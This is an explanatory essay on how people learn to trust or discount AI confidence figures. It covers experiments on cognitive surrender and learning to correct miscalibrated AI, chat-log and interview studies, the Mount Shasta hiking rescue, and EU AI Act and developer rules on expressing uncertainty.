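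If those two effects stayed the same at every level of accuracy, access to the chatbot would help on average whenever it was right more than 37.5% of the time (15/40). This fits the point about copying film answers. How well people do when they defer heavily depends on the quality of the AI, and they may be unable to tell whether it is helping or hurting them.

Shaw and Nave call the behaviour cognitive surrender, which they define as adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from handing a limited task to a tool such as a calculator. The changes in accuracy don't prove that scrutiny was minimal, because a careful person who gives weight to a usually reliable adviser will also do better when the adviser is right and worse when it is wrong. The effect was greater among people who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less and scored lower on fluid intelligence,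 which is better evidence of minimal scrutiny. But these are correlations, and people who find the puzzles hard have more reason to accept help.

In the third experiment, people earned money for right answers and received feedback after every puzzle. This weakened the pattern but did not remove it.

### Learning to correct an AI's confidence

People can do much better when an AI's stated confidence is informative and they can learn how to read it. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people each completed 50 trials. In each trial, they saw moving coloured dots for one second, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence figure. They judged whether the AI was right, learned the answer immediately and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

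There were in fact equal numbers of dots in each colour, so looking harder could not help. The AI was right half the time, and people could succeed only by learning what its confidence figures meant. Each person saw one of four kinds of AI.

| The AI's stated confidence | Best rule | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Accept above 50% | 62% | 86% |
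| Overconfident | Accept above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Accept above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Accept below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People learned to correct for overconfidence and underconfidence as well as they learned to use the standard figures. Those with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They were mentally making the correction that a record-keeper could make for the Inflated forecaster in the first section.

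### How the learning works

Li and Steyvers explain this with a model that has two quantities for each person. Baseline trust, *b*, is how far the person trusts the AI whatever confidence it states. Sensitivity, *w*, is how much the stated confidence affects her. If the AI states confidence *c*, she thinks it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

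The logarithms turn probabilities into log-odds, which are 0 at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts every figure as stated. A lower *b* makes her discount every figure, and with *w* = 0 she ignores them all.

After each trial she compares her estimate with the outcome *g*, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The difference, *g* − *v*, is her prediction error. She then updates both quantities:

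*b* becomes *b* + *α* × (*g* − *v*),

*w* becomes *w* + *β* × (*g* − *v*) × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)).

The learning rates *α* and *β* determine how much one surprise changes her beliefs. They differ from person to person, and each has one value for when the AI was right and another for when it was wrong.

Suppose the AI states 90% confidence to a person with the average starting values, *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. The log-odds of 90% are 2.20, so the right-hand side of the first equation is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12. This makes *v* about 89%, which means she takes the AI's stated confidence almost at face value.

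Now the AI turns out to be wrong, and her prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. For people with the overconfident AI, the average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity. Her new values are

*b* = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19,

*w* = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59.

The next time the AI states 90%, she reads it as about 82%. A second error at 90% would lower her reading to about 71%. If the neighbour in the painkiller example learned about a chatbot in the same way, then after two confident errors he would read a stated 90% as below his threshold of 80%.

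If the AI had been right the first time, her prediction error would have been only 0.11, because she expected it to be right. With the average learning rates for that case, her reading of 90% would have risen from 89% to 92%, a smaller change than after a confident mistake.

At the start, the average person in the model was more inclined to accept an answer than reject it if the AI stated more than about 30% confidence. After 50 trials with the overconfident AI, average trust had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8, which raised the cut-off to about 66%. The best cut-off was 75%, so people had made most of the needed correction.

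### When high confidence means a wrong answer

The reversed AI was right more often when it stated low confidence. A person can correct for overconfidence by lowering *b*, but to correct for reversed confidence she has to make *w* negative, which means abandoning the assumption that an AI is more likely to be right when it is more confident. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they judged no more than 60% of the last twenty trials correctly. In the reversed condition, 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other conditions.

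The non-learners' average sensitivity ended at 0.01, so they had stopped paying attention to the AI's confidence, while the learners reached −2.15. After an error by the AI, the learners' sensitivity changed about thirty times as fast as the non-learners'. This gap in speed describes the difference between the groups precisely but doesn't fully explain it, since people who learned the reversed rule would be expected to show faster learning.

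Lin and colleagues found reversed confidence outside this experiment too, in the Llama agent's forecasts of its own success. Few users would expect confidence to be reversed, and these results suggest that many would not work it out.

### Why practice helped in one case and not in others

The participants who learned to correct the AI received immediate feedback on every answer. In the income experiment, feedback also reduced the influence of the AI's confidence. The published procedure for the film questions includes no feedback after each question, so people had little chance to discover that the AI was repeatedly wrong.

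But Shaw and Nave's participants received feedback too, and many continued to follow wrong answers. They could learn from feedback on one puzzle that the chatbot made mistakes, but not which answer would be wrong next, because the researchers had randomised its accuracy. People also need a signal that separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers gave their participants an unusually good signal, whose discrimination was above 0.99 with the settings they used (except in the reversed condition). If discrimination were 0.75, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues report for language models, and the AI were right half the time, even a perfect learner would correctly judge whether its answer was right on only about 68% of trials.

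Participants also saw about 25 errors in 50 trials. A chatbot that is right 95% of the time would make two or three, so its users would need far more experience to learn when it tends to fail.

Ordinary users seldom get such complete feedback. If the woman with the sore back takes the painkiller and feels fine, she may conclude that the chatbot was right, even though a risky combination often does no harm. If she doesn't take it, she never finds out whether it was safe. A user who distrusts a good system may therefore keep avoiding its advice and never see the evidence that would change her mind. Checking answers against a leaflet or asking a pharmacist would give her feedback without the risk.

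Li and Steyvers suggest that if people can correct for miscalibration, developers may be able to tolerate more of it. That would be risky where users get little feedback, and a learned correction can go out of date. Someone with the final values from the overconfident condition reads a stated 60% as about 32%. If the developer then releases a well-calibrated version, she will reject answers that are right 60% of the time until she learns what the figures now mean.

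## Evidence from real use, interviews and rules for developers

Most people in the experiments answered questions a researcher had chosen, about medicines they weren't taking or houses they weren't buying. Evidence from real use is messier, and researchers can gather it by reading saved conversations, interviewing people about systems made for their work, or examining what happened when a plan went wrong.

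### What users write after an uncertain answer

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 pairs of messages, each an AI system's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from ShareChat, which contains conversations that people published from services such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and from WildChat, which contains ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

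An LLM sorted the users' messages. Suppose a chatbot tells the woman with the sore back that her two medicines are safe together. Replying "Are you sure?" or "What is your source?" counts as checking. Replying "My leaflet says the opposite" counts as challenging, because it offers a competing answer. Going on to ask about the dose counts as accepting. Biswas and Lin set aside messages that didn't respond to a checkable claim, which left 368,644 pairs. Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of them.

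Expressions of uncertainty made little difference to how often users checked or challenged answers. The ratio of checking to accepting was 10% higher after answers that contained one, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 4% higher. If users normally checked 10 answers for every 70 they accepted, they would check 11 for every 70 when the answers expressed uncertainty. The increases were much larger after refusals, at 83% for checking and 109% for challenging. In conversations about technical help, expressions of uncertainty were associated with slightly more checking but less challenging, perhaps because users are more likely to ask about a tentative diagnosis than to argue with it.

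Biswas and Lin controlled for the topic, the model and the length of the answer, but these figures still don't isolate the effect of the wording. Models may hedge more on hard questions, and users may doubt the answers to those questions however they are worded. The features of an answer predicted the user's next move barely better than chance, with discrimination of 0.55. The opening topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation did slightly better, at 0.59.

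Users who had just checked or challenged an answer were 25.5 percentage points more likely to do so at the next opportunity than users who had accepted one. Most of this difference arises because some conversations contain a lot of checking and arguing throughout, so it is only weak evidence that one doubtful answer makes people warier. When Biswas and Lin compared exchanges within the same conversation, the difference almost disappeared, and it was only 3 to 4 points in long conversations.

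Users often have good reason to ask for a source. About 32% of the answers mentioned research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The first figure is probably too high, since a small review confirmed only about two thirds of the cases the software flagged. The second may be too low, because the saved records can lose links that users saw. Even so, many answers referred to outside authorities without giving readers anything to check.

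### What the logs leave out

In this study, "accepting" means only that the user carried on without visibly questioning the answer. The woman may have phoned a pharmacist before asking about the dose, or asked without believing what the chatbot had told her. If she finds a contradiction in her leaflet and tells the chatbot, the log records her challenge but not the check that led to it.

If she reads the answer and takes the tablet without sending another message, the study excludes it. The study is therefore most likely to miss answers that people act on at once.

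Biswas and Lin also did not measure whether the answers were right, so the 28.7% rate could mean that users questioned mostly wrong answers or that they wasted effort questioning mostly right ones. The LLM's coding is also uncertain. One person reviewed 200 messages labelled as checking and 200 labelled as challenging, and agreed with 89% and 92% of the labels respectively. No second person coded the same messages, and the review could not show how many checks the LLM had missed.

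### Forecasts for a hospital ward

Interviewers can ask people what they thought, which logs don't record. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. An experienced shift planner helped them build it, and they tested it with 16 staff at one hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, who plan shifts, and four were nurses.

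All three versions showed the forecast as a dark line. Two also had a lighter band around the line, showing a 95% prediction interval, and a button that opened a short explanation of how to read the band. One of these two also compared last month's forecasts with what had happened. Participants thought aloud while using all three versions.

The researchers scored the answers from 0 to 1, combining the share of named days that were correct with the share of all correct days that the answers included.

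| What the screen showed | Finding days that needed action | Finding the most certain days for care needs | Finding the least certain days for absences | Confidence in decisions (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 0.96 | – | – | 5.0 |
| Forecast and band | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.31 | 3.9 |
| Forecast, band and past accuracy | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 4.4 |

Participants could identify the days that needed action, which the screen also highlighted, but they struggled to find the most and least certain days. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width. Suppose the system expects 6 absences on Monday, with a band from 5 to 7, and 3 on Tuesday, with a band from 0 to 6. Tuesday is much less certain, but someone who looks for the highest point will pick Monday as the less certain day. Some participants could not tell the forecast from its uncertainty, and one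 asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?"

People made these mistakes even after reading the explanation. Rollwagen and colleagues coded 44 remarks about the uncertainty display or its explanation, of which 5 were positive, 23 negative and 16 neutral. Some participants understood the band but didn't know what to do with it. One ward planner saw little use in being told that the program was uncertain, but suggested planning extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict. Nine participants wanted explanations in the forecast view, such as why the system had picked out a particular day.

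Adding the band lowered people's confidence in their decisions by about a point. Lower confidence is the right response if the forecast is less certain than it looked, though Rollwagen and colleagues treat the drop as a drawback. However, many participants had misread the band, so their loss of confidence may have come from confusion. The study can't show whether their plans would have been better or worse, because nobody used them to staff a real ward.

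The prototype also suggested changes to the shift plan, with or without a short reason for each. Participants mostly liked the reasons, but accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without them. When reasons were shown, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the plan. Rollwagen and colleagues suspect that the reasons reassured people instead of helping them check the suggestions. The diagram of claims in the medical experiment may have had a similar effect.

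### People who build forecasting systems

In *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 people who had built prize-winning bots for AI forecasting tournaments. Each bot had to forecast events on its own, giving a probability for a yes-or-no question or a probability distribution for a numerical one.

Some of the builders' problems concerned probabilities. One bot averaged eight forecasts, weighting each by the model's stated confidence. The models usually stated between 50 and 80, so the weights hardly differed. The builder subtracted a constant from every figure to make the lowest 15, so that a forecast with a stated confidence of 80 counted three times as much as one with 50, instead of 1.6 times. This is a sensible response to bunched confidence figures, but the bot was among the less successful in the group. Several builders found that elaborate methods added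 little, and one of the best performers said "complexity is unintuitively bad".

Many of their other worries were about software that failed without showing an error. A mistake in one bot's template put the wrong text into its instructions, but the model still returned a forecast that looked normal. When the same builder changed a prompt for combining forecasts, the model began to make a new forecast without the research behind the old ones. Another bot sometimes failed to make a forecast but reported no error. A stated probability of 70% doesn't account for any of these faults, because the model that produces it has no information about failures in the system around it.

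For one top performer, good research mattered more than clever arithmetic. Asked how many cities a web page would list, his bot counted 29 dots on the page's map and found that the page was last updated in 2022. It also found that the author had since changed jobs, which made another update unlikely, so it gave 29 a probability of 90%. But useful data was often in interactive charts or on restricted sites that bots couldn't read.

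Builders also found it hard to learn how good their bots' forecasts were. They could test a bot on past questions, but a search might turn up an article written after the event. Tests also cost money, about $1 per question for one bot and €3 for another. One builder used only 17 questions. If a perfectly calibrated bot gives each of 17 independent events an 80% probability, the share that happen will typically differ from 80% by about 10 percentage points through chance alone. With 100 questions, the typical difference is still 4 points.

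Once their bots were running, builders mostly looked at forecasts that seemed strange or differed from other people's predictions. This saves time but misses mistakes that look plausible.

### What a small sample can establish

Fifteen or sixteen people are enough to reveal a common problem. If 20% of ward planners would misread the band, there is a 97% chance that at least one of 16 randomly chosen planners would do so (1 − 0.8¹⁶). If only 3% would misread it, the chance is 39%, so a small study can easily miss rare problems.

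A sample of 16 is too small to measure precisely how common a problem is. If half of a random sample that size misread the band, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The planners all worked at one hospital, so they weren't a random sample. The forecasters had all won prizes, so we can't tell whether people whose bots failed made the same choices.

One participant could have made several of the 44 remarks, so 5 out of 44 doesn't mean that 11% of staff liked the display. The coding was also difficult. Agreement between the researchers stayed below their own standard even after they revised the categories, and they then met to settle on a simpler scheme.

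Small samples are better for comparing versions of a display when the same people use all of them. Confidence fell enough after the researchers added the band that the effect was clear with only 16 participants. But the participants always saw the version that showed past accuracy last, so practice may explain some of its results.

### The Mount Shasta rescue

In late August 2026, three novice hikers set out to climb Mount Shasta, a 14,000-foot volcano in California, after planning the trip with Google's Gemini. They left camp at 3 a.m. and didn't reach the summit until 7 p.m., though rangers advise climbers to turn back by noon. They lost the route in the dark, one hurt his knee, and they spent the night in a canyon before rescuers reached them. According to CBS News' *Hikers rescued from California's Mount Shasta*, the sheriff's office called their reliance on Gemini "a critical misstep"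 and said Gemini had advised them to bring far too little food and water.

Other accounts point to causes besides the AI's advice. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* (2026) quotes the lead climbing ranger as saying of the advice, "It wasn't terrible information". He thought the hikers also had "poor mountain sense" and had made bad decisions. According to the US Forest Service account in Fox Weather's *Novice climbers rescued after AI-planned Mount Shasta ascent goes sideways*, the group had also used YouTube and a smartphone app. At 1 p.m., ten hours into the climb, they were only at 11,000 feet. They discussed turning back but went on. Two hours later, one group of climbers told them to turn around and another encouraged them to continue. The phone they were using to navigate died on the way down.

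It isn't clear what Gemini told them about how long the climb would take. Engadget's *PSA* reports that Gemini said eight hours, while the sheriff's statement mentions only a "planned 8 hour ascent". These accounts quote just a few words of the advice, such as the claim that fats "take too long to digest". Several explanations therefore remain possible, and each would need different evidence.

| What may have gone wrong | Evidence that would show it |
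|---|---|
| The hikers didn't tell Gemini that they were novices | Their messages |
| Gemini's estimate was wrong for their route and experience | Its replies, compared with local rangers' estimates |
| The estimate was reasonable, but Gemini left out how much times vary | The exact wording of its replies |
| Gemini gave a warning and they overlooked it | The replies, and an interview about how they read them |
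| They understood the risk and went on anyway | An interview about what they believed at 1 p.m. |

A better warning might have persuaded the hikers to pack more food. It is less clear that it would have made them turn back, because by 1 p.m. they already knew the climb was taking longer than planned. After their rescue, they said they had relied too much on AI and too little on their own critical thinking, but knowing how the hike ended may have affected how they remembered their reasons.

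Incident databases can make such a case look more settled than it is. An AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI-Guided Hike Leads to Rescue on Mount Shasta* (2026) attributes the harm to "overreliance on AI-generated guidance", but Financial Express says it is unclear how much of it was due to the hikers and their interaction with Gemini. We also can't tell from a single rescue how often such plans fail, because rescue reports don't include people who planned a climb with a chatbot and turned back in time.

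### What the EU AI Act requires

Articles 13 and 14 of the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, set rules on how people should learn about a system's limits, but they apply only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, to give instructions to the organisations that use them. The instructions must state what level of accuracy to expect, how the provider measured it, and what foreseeable circumstances could change it. Where appropriate, they must also describe how the system performs for particular groups of people.

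Article 14, on human oversight, requires providers to design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much.

These duties have not yet started. The EU has moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as those in hiring and education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already come under EU safety law, such as many medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

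Article 13 requires information about a system's overall accuracy but not a confidence figure for each answer, so a doctor may still not know which answers to doubt. The rule on particular groups could help a great deal, for example if it led the provider of drug-interaction software to report that the software is less accurate for patients with kidney disease.

Accuracy figures also depend on experts agreeing on the right answers. İlgen, Tolias and colleagues (2026) note in *Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* that databases sometimes classify the same genetic variant differently, and that laboratory evidence may be missing. A system could match one database almost perfectly and still leave a doctor unsure whether a variant matters.

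The nurse-scheduling study shows why Article 14 will be hard to satisfy in practice. The prototype had a band for uncertainty and a button explaining it, which might look adequate in a compliance document, yet many users misread the band. A provider would have better evidence if it tested whether users could interpret the display. (Whether a scheduling system is high-risk depends partly on whether it assigns work on the basis of people's behaviour or personal traits.)

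Neither article would normally have helped the hikers, because a general-purpose chatbot used to plan a holiday is not a high-risk system under the Act. The same is usually true when the woman with the sore back asks such a chatbot about a painkiller. The developers' own rules have more effect on what those users see.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, the early 2025 edition classifies "express uncertainty" and "ask clarifying questions when appropriate" as guidelines, the kind of rule that developers and users can most easily override, and places "do not lie" one level higher.

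That edition's rule of thumb is to express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. This is close to the advice from decision theory, but the model would need some information about each user's stakes to follow it well.

The first edition, from May 2024, also ranked five results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The order is sensible, but it doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose the five results score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, a confident answer scores 4*p* on average, a hedged one 1 + 2*p*, and no answer 2. All three are equal at 50%. Above that a confident answer is best, and below it no answer is best, so hedging is never the single best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −6 instead of 0, hedging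 is best between 50% and 87.5%. A developer therefore has to decide how bad each kind of error is, not just which is worse.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats calibration as part of honesty. Anthropic wants Claude to acknowledge uncertainty when it is relevant and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. In a summary also titled *Claude's Constitution*, hugobowne adds that honesty excludes "epistemic cowardice", or giving vague answers to avoid controversy, and quotes the document's warning that being overly cautious carries real risks. As written, these principles rule out the self-protective hedges that people use and that a model might copy.

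### Commitments and compliance

A written rule shows what a developer wants its models to do, but not how often they do it. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI said it was publishing early results on how well its models followed the document. Anthropic's evaluation of whether Claude follows the constitution groups calibration with other aspects of honesty. A single score for a whole document, or for honesty overall, could be high even if a model regularly sounded too sure. Calibration tests like those described earlier are more informative, especially when someone other than the developer runs them.

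In the independent puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, GPT-5.5 seldom asked for clarification, although many of the instructions were unclear. A puzzle isn't an ordinary conversation, and the guideline to ask clarifying questions "when appropriate" leaves room for judgement, but the result is a reason not to assume that the model follows the guideline.

Google has said that AI Overviews, its AI-generated search summaries, will tell people when it is important to seek expert advice or verify the information. But Gregory reported in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the company was playing down warnings that the summaries' medical advice might be wrong.

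Even a developer that followed all these rules might not give users what they asked for. The ward planners wanted to know why a particular day was uncertain and what they should do about it. Users in the conversation logs asked for sources, and the bot builders needed better tests and warnings when something broke. The developers' rules mostly concern whether a model's wording matches its confidence. The AI Act comes closer to what the planners wanted. It requires providers, where applicable, to include information that helps organisations interpret a system's output, but it doesn't explicitly require a reason for each doubtful forecast.

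Rollwagen and colleagues recommend putting advice in the display itself, such as a suggestion to have a spare nurse available when absences are hard to predict. They haven't tested this. Planners wouldn't have to interpret an uncertainty band, but they should be able to set how much worse it is to be a nurse short than to pay one who isn't needed, since this may differ between an intensive-care unit and a quieter ward.
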